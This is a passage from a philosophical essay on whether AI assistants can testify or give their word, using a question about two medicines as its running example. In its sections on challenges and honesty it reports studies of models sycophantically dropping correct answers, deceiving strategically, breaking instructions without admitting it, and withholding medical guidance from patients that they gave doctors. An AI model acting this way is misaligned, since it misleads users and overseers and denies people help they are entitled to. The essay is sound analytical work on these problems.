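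An assistant can at least appear to defend its answers. If the user asks why it thinks the medicines are safe together, it will give reasons, and if she says it made a mistake, it may well apologise. But Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that real apologies express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots produce the words because they echo what people say. Besides, an assistant that withdrew true answers as readily as false ones wouldn't be defending them. A better test would be whether it withdraws an answer when the objection is good and keeps it when the objection is bad. Researchers could measure that, and a system could pass without feeling remorse.

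Sparrow and Flenady appeal to remorse to defend the third premise, that machines are not moral agents. They argue that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse, and of ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. Following Wittgenstein, they add that we distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences by looking at people's faces and listening to their voices, and that the distinction has no content where nobody could ever make such judgments. They ask what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse.

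A man who never feels remorse can still tell someone when the train leaves, and she can still hold him to it. This isn't quite a counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's view, which requires only that remorse be conceivable, as it is in a human being. Companies are a harder case for the view, since a drug company has no face or voice, but people hold it responsible for what it prints in a package leaflet. Sparrow and Flenady may say that the responsibility belongs to the people who work there. If so, the apparent speaker itself doesn't need an expressive body, and it becomes less clear why an AI assistant's lack of one should settle whether it can give assurance.

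They admit that this defence is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve them equally well. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a speaker owes responsibility for a speech act to the particular person addressed, and that we can't supply it by treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy. It finds the chatbot itself the best candidate for bearing this responsibility, so either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady choose the first option. But someone who is more confident that chatbots speak than that only moral agents can answer for speech has reason to choose the second.

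### Stopping at a red light

Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT, unlike the parrot, can at least sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green. But they argue that concepts also have consequences for action, and that ChatGPT can neither stop when a light turns red nor "be held responsible if it should fail to do so". They think this casts doubt on whether it has the concept of red at all, just as the child's failure to run casts doubt on what she means by "fire".

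The first half of the remark now gives their view little support. Their paper opens with driverless vehicles on public roads, and those vehicles stop at red lights. Driving software differs from a chatbot, but developers also connect language models to tools, so a system can act on what it has just told someone. An assistant that says two medicines interact could leave one of them off the user's repeat order. One that gave the warning and ordered both anyway would resemble the child who doesn't run. We can check case by case whether a system's actions fit its words, and no general fact about machines guarantees that they won't. The ability to act also can't be strictly necessary, since a paralysed man who can't run from a fire still understands the word "fire".

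The second half of the remark is still true, because a driverless car that runs a red light is no more to blame than a chatbot is. But this only restates the premise that machines aren't moral agents, and gives no further reason to deny that a system which acts on its words understands them.

Some readers of Brandom would give the body a different role. A contributor to a symposium published by Syndicate argues that, on Brandom's account, a person can report what she observes only because she also has many other abilities to sense and respond to things. This requirement might disqualify a text-only model from reporting that something is red. It matters less in the medicines example, because the pharmacist has probably read about the interaction rather than observed it.

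### Station announcements and normative assessment

Elizabeth Fricker reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Brandom. Her *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015) describes testimony as an intentional act in which a speaker offers her word to an audience, so she dismisses station announcements as "fake testimony". A hearer who takes a speaker's word is committed to thinking that the speaker knows what she is talking about. Fricker therefore denies that a source need only be reliable. She holds that only people who know something can properly offer their word on it, and that a hearer can gain knowledge by taking their word only if they know it. Jennifer Lackey replied in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that the speaker's reliability is what matters, which is consistent with her view of Stella and Bertha.

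An assistant fails Fricker's test if it lacks either intentions or knowledge. Fricker lets passengers go on believing the station announcements, which also fail it, but in the passage that Freiman quotes, she limits this to "this case". The passenger presumably believes the announcement because a railway company with a timetable set it up. Somebody there knows when the train leaves, or could easily find out. But perhaps nobody at an AI company has ever considered whether the two medicines a user asks about are safe together. A user who learns that the "pharmacist" in a chat window was a language model may therefore lose part of her basis for believing its answer, at least until she knows something about the model's record.

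Sanford Goldberg requires that a testifier be open to "full-blooded normative assessment", meaning that we can judge it as rational or irrational and as responsible or irresponsible. This is a weaker requirement than Sparrow and Flenady's, because a source could meet it without being able to feel remorse or suffer punishment. People already call a chatbot's answers inconsistent or badly supported, but Goldberg can reply that they are assessing the output, as they might assess a faulty printout. On this view, any criticism of the source should be directed at the programmer or the user.

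It is natural to blame the programmer when an ordinary program fails, because somebody wrote the faulty line. But no programmer writes the false sentence a language model generates about a drug, and the model's developers may have taken every reasonable precaution. This doesn't make the model a proper target of criticism, but it means that our habit of blaming programmers is weaker evidence against criticizing a language model than against criticizing an ordinary program.

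In *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) adopt Faulkner's view of trust and stress that speakers who mislead others risk their reputations and the goods that come with being trusted. They argue that AI systems do not face these social risks, so AI output only resembles testimony.

Proponents of this view also use an argument that Bernard Williams made in 1973. A person who says something she doesn't believe may be lying, and there is nothing wrong with her mind. If a machine's internal state points to one answer and it prints another, Williams says, it has broken down. He concludes that because a machine can't be insincere, it can't be sincere either, and it asserts things only metaphorically. His argument is more convincing about a speedometer than about a language model. A model that writes a short story on request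 produces many false sentences and is working as intended. The explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment also mostly failed to convey the models' internal confidence. Neither is a lie, but a mismatch between a model's internal state and its words is evidently not always a breakdown.

### Cooperation and respect

Someone who thinks chatbots testify could concede that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions and still say that they make "quasi-assertions", which pass on knowledge in the same way as human assertions. Mahrad Almotahari (2025) tries to rebut this reply in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* by looking at how assertion passes on knowledge when everything goes well.

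His answer is that it does so through cooperation. According to Paul Grice, people in a conversation tend to contribute what its purpose requires, which usually means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari thinks this takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. He imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help and then, as they begin to explain, saying that he was just curious and wishing them luck. From here he argues:

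1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, someone who receives discursive respect ought to return it, because otherwise she benefits from the other's efforts without doing her share. She owes a friend an explanation or an apology if she walks off while he is in the middle of a sentence, but she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still writing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for her, since she would otherwise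 have owed it some in return. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares to the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting virtual animals.

But the user may owe the chatbot nothing for either of two reasons. It may have shown her no respect, or it may have given her goals the weight they deserved and still have no claim on her, because nothing she does can make it worse off. Almotahari himself suggests that models aren't owed respect because they can't suffer the relevant kind of harm, such as being made to feel small. That alone would explain why she owes it nothing. He can reply that discursive respect includes a claim to respect in return. But he would then need to explain why the user's knowledge should depend on that claim, and not just on the chatbot's tendency to find out what she needs and answer correctly.

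He also argues, more directly, that developers train language models to continue text plausibly, whether or not the result is true. Some people in the industry have called the models bullshitters, meaning speakers who don't care about the truth. The charge fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers often reward correct answers. But it still partly applies, because the usual benchmarks also reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues showed.

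Almotahari then questions whether language models know what their sentences mean. He borrows a comparison from Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort the final positions of chess games into wins and non-wins wouldn't understand winning unless she knew that players normally try to win. Similarly, understanding truth involves knowing how to aim one's assertions at it for the sake of one's listeners. If language models lack this knowledge, it is unclear how they could know the meaning of a sentence that is true or false. He presents this as a challenge to their defenders, and it is only as strong as the earlier claim about respect.

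A user can still learn things from an assistant. Almotahari allows that language models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks and some animal signals do, but he claims that they don't do it by giving their word.

### Reputation and follow-up questions

TsviBT's LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes the case from the reader's point of view. Two people might publish identical texts after thinking in very different ways, and, on this view, readers would still care which process produced the text because they want to engage with the thinking as well as the words.

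Two of the essay's demands bear on assurance. First, people should stake some of their reputation on what they assert. Others can then keep track of who is right about mathematics, say, and who is right about dealing with emotions, and weigh each person's word accordingly. Second, assertions should be open to questions. Suppose David is deciding whether to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has only one source, and he can find that out only by asking. TsviBT describes AI text as unsourced summaries of what people more or less agree on, with nobody behind them to question.

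A user can question an assistant at any hour, but its replies come from the same process as the original answer, as a lawyer discovered after asking ChatGPT about cases it had invented. Follow-up questions help when they produce something the user can check independently, such as a link to a page that supports the claim.

TsviBT also writes that there is no mind behind the text that investigates or corrects itself. Commenters on the essay objected that GPT-5, given a hard enough scientific task, wrote code, corrected itself and looked up information on obscure topics. One of them conceded that the model learned nothing lasting from the exchange, since nobody updated it afterwards. TsviBT replied that the investigations that matter are those that produce new concepts. That standard is much higher than the user's question about medicines requires.

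Another commenter cared far more about how well a text matches the world than about whether a humanlike mind produced it. How reasonable this is depends on the text. In one example from the same discussion, the text is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture and that anyone can easily verify. It would be just as valuable if an AI system turned out to have generated it. In another, the text is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes, which would be worthless if an AI system turned out to have generated it.

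The answer about the medicines falls somewhere in between. Its truth doesn't depend on anyone having witnessed anything, so it could still be true if a machine turned out to have written it. But the user can't check it as she could check the number, so she would like somebody to vouch for it.

### Present systems and later ones

These arguments differ in how much they would apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

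| Argument | What a system would need | Could a later system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Flenady | Moral agency | No, if this takes a body that can express remorse, as they believe |
| Fricker | Knowledge, and the intention to offer its word | Perhaps |
| Goldberg | To be rational and responsible enough for others to assess it | Perhaps |
| Álvarez and Espinosa | A place within human social norms | Doubtful, since they treat testimony as a human institution |
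| Almotahari | Discursive respect | Yes, if it became vulnerable to the right kind of harm |
| TsviBT | Continuing thought, and a reputation at stake | Perhaps; the essay describes systems "as of 2025" |

The claim that no machine can ever give assurance rests on the most disputed premise in the case, that machines can never be moral agents. Sparrow and Flenady cite a near consensus that machines aren't moral agents, but the philosophers they quote make different claims. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä report a majority view about present-day robots and AI agents. Deborah Johnson says that computer systems can never be moral agents, because they have no mental states and no intentions arising from freedom. Someone who accepts only the view that Hakli and Mäkelä report has reason to believe there is a testimony gap today, but not that it is permanent.

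TsviBT argues that text a person gets from an AI system and posts under her own name is not her testimony, a point that would hold even if AI systems turned out to have minds. A commenter observed that the same is true of text from a human ghostwriter, so the objection is to the person who posts the text and doesn't show that the system can't testify. It also doesn't apply to a user who knows she is talking to an assistant.

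Other shortcomings look like engineering problems. A developer could build an assistant that records what it has told each user, detects when new evidence contradicts it, and contacts the user to correct the mistake. The user could also return to it with a complaint, much as she can return to the pharmacist's counter. These changes would weaken TsviBT's objections, and perhaps Goldberg's. Sparrow and Flenady would still deny that the assistant had given her its word, because it couldn't be sorry for misleading her.

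## The case that AI systems can give assurance or something close to it

Three claims about AI speech are easy to confuse: that AI output is a kind of testimony, that AI systems can assert things, and that they can assure people of things. The assurance view needs the third. Anyone who assures a user of something also asserts it and testifies to it, but people can testify or assert without giving assurance. A private diary can be testimony for a historian although its author promised nothing to any reader, and Schmitt's exam candidates assert things without assuring anyone of them. A defence of AI testimony, or even AI assertion, therefore doesn't by itself show that AI systems can give users assurance.

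### Testimony without a speaker's responsibility

Freiman sets three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony. The output must state a proposition, or at least let someone infer one. An AI system must generate the output and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must feel to the user much like hearing the same thing from a person. The assistant's answer about the two medicines meets these conditions. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't, because no AI composed the instruction. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother doesn't either, because the message is your brother's testimony.

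Freiman deliberately leaves responsibility out of his account of AI-testimony. He agrees that AI systems have no intentions, that nobody can assess them as responsible agents, and that they aren't proper objects of trust. He refers these questions to the people and institutions behind the system, without saying how to divide responsibility among them. On his account, AI-testimony could therefore be widespread even if no AI system gave assurances.

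He also says little about warrant in his definition. Read literally, it implies that a user has knowledge whenever the three conditions hold and the proposition is true, even if an unreliable chatbot made a lucky guess. He presumably means to classify knowledge that the user has on some further ground.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, looks for that ground in how the user treats the output. Someone who keeps her clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes it is 1:45. In a possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks and decided to sell his own. Neither takes the source at face value, so Iizuka says both regard it as an instrument, even though one source is a person. Chatbots are well suited to this use. ChatGPT sometimes translated the epistemologist's term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a lawsuit, and a user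 who knew this could substitute the right word. A source used in this way needn't be accurate as long as its errors follow a pattern. Users can find the pattern by repeating a question in ways that would be rude to a person, and then share it with millions of others.

If the user does take an answer at face value, she regards the system as a testifier, and her warrant depends on its accuracy and on her own ability to filter. Iizuka gives a simple formula. If *a* is the share of the system's statements that are true, and *b* is the chance that she correctly accepts a true statement or rejects a false one, then:

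probability that her belief is true = *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If a system is right only 60% of the time, 93% of the beliefs that a user with 90% filtering ability forms from its answers would be true. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter so well, and they don't seem to. If users accepted right and wrong answers at the rates that participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment did, only about 71% of the beliefs they formed from this system would be true.

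On this account, the same answer can be testimony for one user and an instrument reading for another. But a user can't make the assistant responsible for its answer by taking it at face value, just as Anna couldn't turn Stephen's musing about her mother into a telling by believing it.

### Robots that can deceive

Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that testifiers, unlike instruments, can deceive. A sundial may be wrong, but it can't mislead anyone on purpose. He concludes that some robots can testify, since engineers can design robots to deceive. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also argues from deception, and concludes that no intermediate category is needed between human testimony and instrument readings.

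Widely available chatbots now appear able to deceive strategically, which Iizuka doubted in 2024. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and other Google researchers (2026), treats such deceit as a failure that developers still struggle to detect and prevent. It further weakens Bernard Williams's argument that machines can be neither sincere nor insincere. But the ability to deceive, which a con man also has, shows that a speaker's truthfulness isn't automatic, and the hearer still needs some reason to count on it.

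According to Ganapini's (2021) *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, Wheeler thinks testimony depends on a social kind of trust that is meant to form bonds within a community and lets us blame people who tell us falsehoods. We might have to settle the moral status of robots before deciding whether they deserve this trust. Alternatively, if people form relationships with robots and come to see them as honest or deceitful, robots may become part of this practice anyway. This plausibly explains how robot testimony could arise as a custom, but it doesn't give any particular user an entitlement, because people can regard a source as an honest friend when it is neither.

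### Treating an AI system as if it testified

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that inventing new categories of testimony achieves little. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The essay may not meet Freiman's conditions because the student chose it, though it seems to be the sort of case they should cover. Even with a perfect definition, people still wouldn't know when to believe the output.

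Bell would keep the ordinary concept of testimony, which excludes AI systems, but reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers. This borrows from Mary Hesse's theory of how scientists use one system to reason about another by analogy. We may carry a feature over from the model (human testifiers) to the target (AI systems) if the two share observable properties, those properties produce the feature in the model, and no known difference would prevent the target from having it. A layperson choosing between two experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. AI systems also have track records and biases, so the same considerations should help her choose between two of them.

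This seems a sensible way to choose an assistant, but it can't show that the assistant gives its word. Bell also lists properties that humans have and AI systems lack, including sincerity, relationships with other speakers, practical vulnerability to the consequences of what they say, and the capacity to be the target of real resentment. Assurance depends on these properties, so by Bell's own rule the analogy fails for assurance.

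### Whether chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, informing people is arguably part of what tuned chatbots are for, since people keep using them because they are informative often enough. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and researchers complain about a false sentence in an answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots to some extent do what we expect of anyone who makes an assertion, which is to defend and explain it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unfounded.

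Critics reply that a speaker must understand her words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what her listener thinks, and be subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne argue that all of these come in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about his day is doing something like asserting, though he may meet none of the four conditions in full. They also cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The patterns therefore played some of the role that beliefs play, though this doesn't show that the models have beliefs. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between an answering machine and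 a person.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set a stricter test. A system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think models tuned for correctness may pass the first part but fail the second. Williams and Bayne explain that sanctioning requires that people track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can track a chatbot's record, and human ratings shape its behaviour during training. But nothing seems to be bad for it, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

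Butlin and Viebahn support this with an imaginary thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press its complaints button enough times. The thermometer responds to criticism, yet nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that its users have punished it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It also can't defend a reading, switch to pretending, or represent anything abstractly. If we add these abilities one at a time, it becomes less obvious that the thermometer isn't asserting anything. This is a good reply about assertion, but their own comparison with a child suggests that little follows about assurance. Parents can learn where their son has been when he says "zoo!", but they won't think he has broken his word if he was actually at the farm.

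### The strongest version of the case

Defenders of AI assurance do best to start from the norms-of-assertion version of the view, which doesn't require a speaker to make anything like a promise. Suppose developers train an assistant to state only what it has sufficient grounds for. Testers and users criticise it when it breaks this rule, and further training changes its behaviour. When a user challenges an answer, the assistant gives its grounds, and it withdraws the answer if they turn out to be bad.

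The system's user could then predict that its answer will be true, as she might with a thermometer, and also hold the answer to a standard that the system is supposed to meet. Freiman and Boaz Miller call this kind of attitude "quasi-trust" because it rests on norms as well as past performance.

Butlin and Viebahn would object that the assistant has nothing to lose. How much this matters depends on why a speaker needs something to lose. In the earlier pharmacist example, the prospect of complaints led the pharmacist to look up more of his answers, which supported the user's belief. If training makes an assistant equally careful, its inability to suffer does not make it less likely to be right. A stake matters more if the user is supposed to have a claim against the speaker, since it is hard to see what the user could demand of the assistant by complaining to it.

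The timing also differs. The pharmacist is accountable to a particular customer for a particular answer, while training adjusts a model in response to large numbers of past outputs. A user's complaint tonight will usually not change the model that answers them tomorrow.

### What models do when a user objects

For this case to work for actual assistants, they must give up wrong answers when challenged and keep right ones. Early results were poor. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked assistants questions, then told them the answer didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

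In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when the objection included a citation.

These figures come from older models, so they don't show how often a current assistant changes its answer when challenged, but they suggest what to measure. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right, and its user challenges every answer.

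| How the assistant responds | Right answers it keeps | Wrong answers it keeps | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way half the time, whether right or wrong | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% |
| Never gives way | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| Gives way mostly when wrong | 85 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 97% |

A user learns nothing by challenging an assistant that always stands by its answers, or one that always gives in. The challenge is informative only if the assistant stands by its answers more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

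Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, discuss the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. They count two failures, inventing the cases and later confirming them, and note that testing only first answers would miss the second. They also cite MetaMedQA, a benchmark that checks whether models notice when none of the answers offered is correct. High scores on standard medical tests didn't reliably predict this ability.

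### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train for honesty directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without reporting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

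This result is encouraging, but a model can report only the faults it can detect. If it is mistaken about how two drugs interact, it may honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

The method also bears on the dispute about stakes. We tend to value a pharmacist's admission of error partly because he loses something by making it. OpenAI's researchers obtained admissions from a system by removing the penalty for making them. If a system can report honestly when it loses nothing by doing so, then a stake in one's credibility can produce honesty but is not necessary for it.

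Developers' written rules supply something like explicit norms of assertion. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should basically never lie, even to be kind. This rule covers sincere assertions but not role-play, brainstorming or persuasive essays that a user has requested, which is close to the distinction Williams and Bayne draw between a chatbot's modes. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models not to lie or flatter, and to express uncertainty. Because the rules are public, a user can point to the one that an answer broke.

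A model that recites and follows its rules has not necessarily undertaken to keep them. Children also learn honesty through training long before they could agree to it, but they grow up to be people who can examine the rule, accept it as their own and apologise for breaking it. Whether a model has done anything comparable is again the question of moral agency.

### A record and the freedom not to answer

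Even an assistant that passed all these tests would lack some of what backs a pharmacist's word, such as a lasting record of what it has said. Many assistants now store notes between conversations, but these are mostly about the user and seldom about what the assistant told her. An assistant's reputation exists mainly among its users, who can share their experiences on a larger scale than any pharmacist's customers could. However, that reputation belongs to a particular version, which the company may replace next month.

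Another gap is the freedom to withhold one's word. If a source answers every question, users learn nothing from the fact that it answered. Assistants sometimes decline, but users can't always tell why. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant for professionals that declined 40–70% of requests when its library held about 50 reports. Users took the refusals as a sign that the system didn't work well. After the library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the assistant declined fewer than 10% of requests, and users began to see a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was too weak.

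Some refusals have nothing to do with evidence. IatroBench, which Karnatak and colleagues also discuss, presented 22 medical cases to five models with the same clinical facts, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The models gave the doctors fuller guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic suggestion to seek professional help. The patient couldn't tell whether the model lacked the answer, had learned in training to withhold it, or a filter had removed it.

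A pharmacist, like an AI assistant, follows rules about what he may say. But he can usually tell the customer whether he is unsure or not allowed to answer, and an assistant could learn to do the same. It is less clear that an assistant could refuse to vouch for something based on its own judgment, as a pharmacist might when he disagrees with official advice. Moran would consider it a serious lack if it couldn't, because he thinks a speaker's word counts only if she gives it freely.

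### Two functional substitutes

Two proposals from 2026 aim to give users the benefits of assurance without addressing whether machines can give it. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to have three properties that others can verify. The system must be competent, which includes keeping up with change. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic church's views. Its claims must be falsifiable, so it should be able to produce its evidence, say how it weighed conflicting sources, and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. It should also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting its limits and revising its views.

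Marchal and colleagues would also build an infrastructure of records around the system. Cryptographic credentials would identify its developer, version and main training data. Systems would log their exchanges with one another, and a separate "verifier" system could examine the logs when two of them disagreed. This would partly supply the missing record, though Marchal and colleagues warn that such tracking could also be used for surveillance. They also acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible story about an answer they reached in some other way, in which case it can't serve as an audit trail.

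Karnatak and colleagues begin with the philosophical idea that a trustworthy speaker is competent and attends to her audience's needs. They use this idea to derive three conditions for high-stakes professional work, and the conditions also fit the question about medicines.

| Condition | What the system must do | A failure in the medicines case |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Signal its limits in a way the user can act on, and keep doing so when she asks again | It drops its warning about kidney disease when she asks if it is sure |
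| Epistemic access | Let her check whether the evidence supports the claim, and challenge the answer | It links to a real leaflet that says nothing about the second drug |
| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Treat her as a credible person whose need for guidance matters | It gives a doctor the answer and gives her a referral |

A misleading link is harder to catch than an invented one, because the user has to read the source to find the problem. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation of three specialist legal research tools in which between 17% and 33% of queries produced either invented sources or real ones that didn't support the claim.

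They hold that all three conditions are necessary. Reliabilists will find this too strict, and so should many reductionists. A nurse who has used a thermometer for years is surely warranted in believing its readings, even though nobody can question it. An assistant with an excellent record on common drugs might similarly support a user's belief, even if it explained its answers badly. The conditions are more convincing as a list of what users need when they don't have evidence of such a record.

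The two proposals mostly offer evidence that the user can inspect or features that make the answer more likely to be true. The demand that a system attend to its audience comes closer to assurance, which for Hinchman includes an undertaking to meet the hearer's needs. An assistant that asked about the user's kidneys before answering would meet her needs without having undertaken to do so. It would provide nearly all the benefit of assurance if assurance supports belief by fitting answers to the people who ask, but much less if the user also needs someone who owes her an explanation when the answer is wrong.

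## Whether developers, deployers and professionals give the assurance instead

People who trust a bridge are relying largely on the engineers who worked out how much it could carry and the inspectors who have looked at it since. If it collapses, they will blame those people rather than the steel. Perhaps users trust AI systems in the same indirect way. Even if the assistant can't give its word that the two medicines are safe together, somebody else might: the developer that built it, a pharmacy chain that put it on its website (the deployer), or a pharmacist who repeats its answer.

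Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output can justify a belief only if people vouch for the machine, which means treating its output as a commitment they may have to defend. Somebody has usually done this before the rest of us start using the machine, so we suppose we are relying on the machine when we are relying on the person who vouched for it. They think this is why so few people have noticed the testimony gap.

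### Who is qualified to vouch for a machine

Someone who vouches for a machine usually needs some way of telling whether it is working properly, but she doesn't always have to explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady say it may be enough that she has watched it prove reliable over time and that her peers respect her judgement. Membership of a professional body and a record of sound decisions also help to qualify her. Sparrow and Flenady accept that this is somewhat circular, because she shows that she is reliable by giving reasons, which is also how she defends the machine.

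An expert's assurance may also cover less than people want it to. If police treat a program's predictions as grounds for arresting members of a minority they have long over-policed, an expert's testimony that the program works reliably doesn't justify the arrests. In the medicines case, a tester might truthfully report that an assistant is accurate without having checked what happens when patients forget to mention their kidney disease.

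Sparrow and Flenady say that vouching never closes the testimony gap, which can be "only plastered over". One of their reasons is that a community may later decide it was irresponsible to accept a machine's output, much as a later judge may overturn a precedent. But this is also true of human speakers, as Stapel's colleagues discovered. Their other reason, which is specific to machines, is that someone who vouches for a machine, like its user, can't pass a challenge on to it, so the challenge always comes back to her.

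Asking people to give the assurance also risks making them vouch for things they can't assess. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, discuss the suggestion that students should take responsibility for the accuracy of what generative AI contributes to their work. A student using a chatbot to learn a subject is badly placed to judge its answers, and so is a user with no medical training who asks it a medical question.

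### Speaking through a machine

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposed that people and companies can speak through machines that compose their own messages. He had in mind systems such as Google Maps, which could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human being had ever considered. The program determines the content of the message, but Nickel thinks that it would be absurd to hold the program accountable for it, and that either a person or company is ultimately responsible or nobody is.

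Nickel's model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. Bart doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so he leaves those details to her, but Lisa is his proxy, and anyone who wants to know why she bought the flour should ask him. Nickel thinks law or convention can set up the same relationship between a company and its program. He also foresaw that companies might try to escape it. In his example, a program sells plane tickets after missing a price rise, and the company refuses to honour the sales because they didn't reflect its intentions.

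Williams and Bayne object that in most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody is in Bart's position. The proxy account works better for Green and Michel's case of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. Williams and Bayne see a dilemma even there, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot is like a proxy who reads out a script, it asserts nothing itself and is no more a speaker than a talking clock. A proxy with more freedom makes his own assertions about what his principal believes, but to be like him the chatbot would need the understanding and attitudes that critics say it lacks.

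A user who only wants somebody to have given her their word needn't care whether the chatbot is a speaker too. But the chatbot doesn't fit either kind of proxy for the company. Nobody at the company wrote the sentence about the two medicines for the chatbot to pass on, and the company probably has no opinion about them for it to put in its own words.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* similarly concludes that a company is responsible for its chatbot but not for many of the particular things it says. The paper imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes a year to adapt to its owner. If the device orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the owner an apology. If it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, she can't reasonably resent Amazon, which warned her that the device would make mistakes while it learned. That seems right about the weather, perhaps because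 so little depends on it. If the device had wrongly told her that two medicines were safe to take together, she could fairly ask why Amazon let it answer such questions while it was still learning.

### Vouching for an answer nobody has considered

The bridge engineers didn't need to consider the user's car, because one calculation covers every car below a certain weight. No calculation like that covers an assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about medicines in a month and gets 98% of them right. If the company gave its word for each answer, it would be vouching for about 20,000 wrong answers. The publisher of an encyclopedia also expects some errors, but somebody wrote each entry and presumably had grounds for it.

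The company can honestly vouch only for the 98% figure. Its staff have test results to support it, and a user who believes them can infer that her answer is probably right. If the true figure was 80% and the company knew it, she can complain that the company misled her. But she has no such complaint if the figure was 98% and her answer was one of the wrong ones, because what the company told her was true. The company has therefore given her ordinary human testimony about a machine's error rate, but no assurance about her medicines.

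A company could still take responsibility for every answer without looking at any of them, just as someone who signs a blank cheque is committed to whatever amount the holder writes in. The user would then have somebody to complain to. But the company's promise would be evidence that an answer is true only if it made the company more careful.

The company can also mislead her without considering her question. In another of Nickel's examples, a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The engineers never thought about the particular junction where a driver turns the wrong way, but she is still entitled to feel deceived. A developer could also build an assistant to favour an advertiser's painkiller. Users can therefore trust a company, in Baier's sense, to be honest and careful in building an assistant,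 even though it can't give them its word on each answer.

### When a professional repeats the answer

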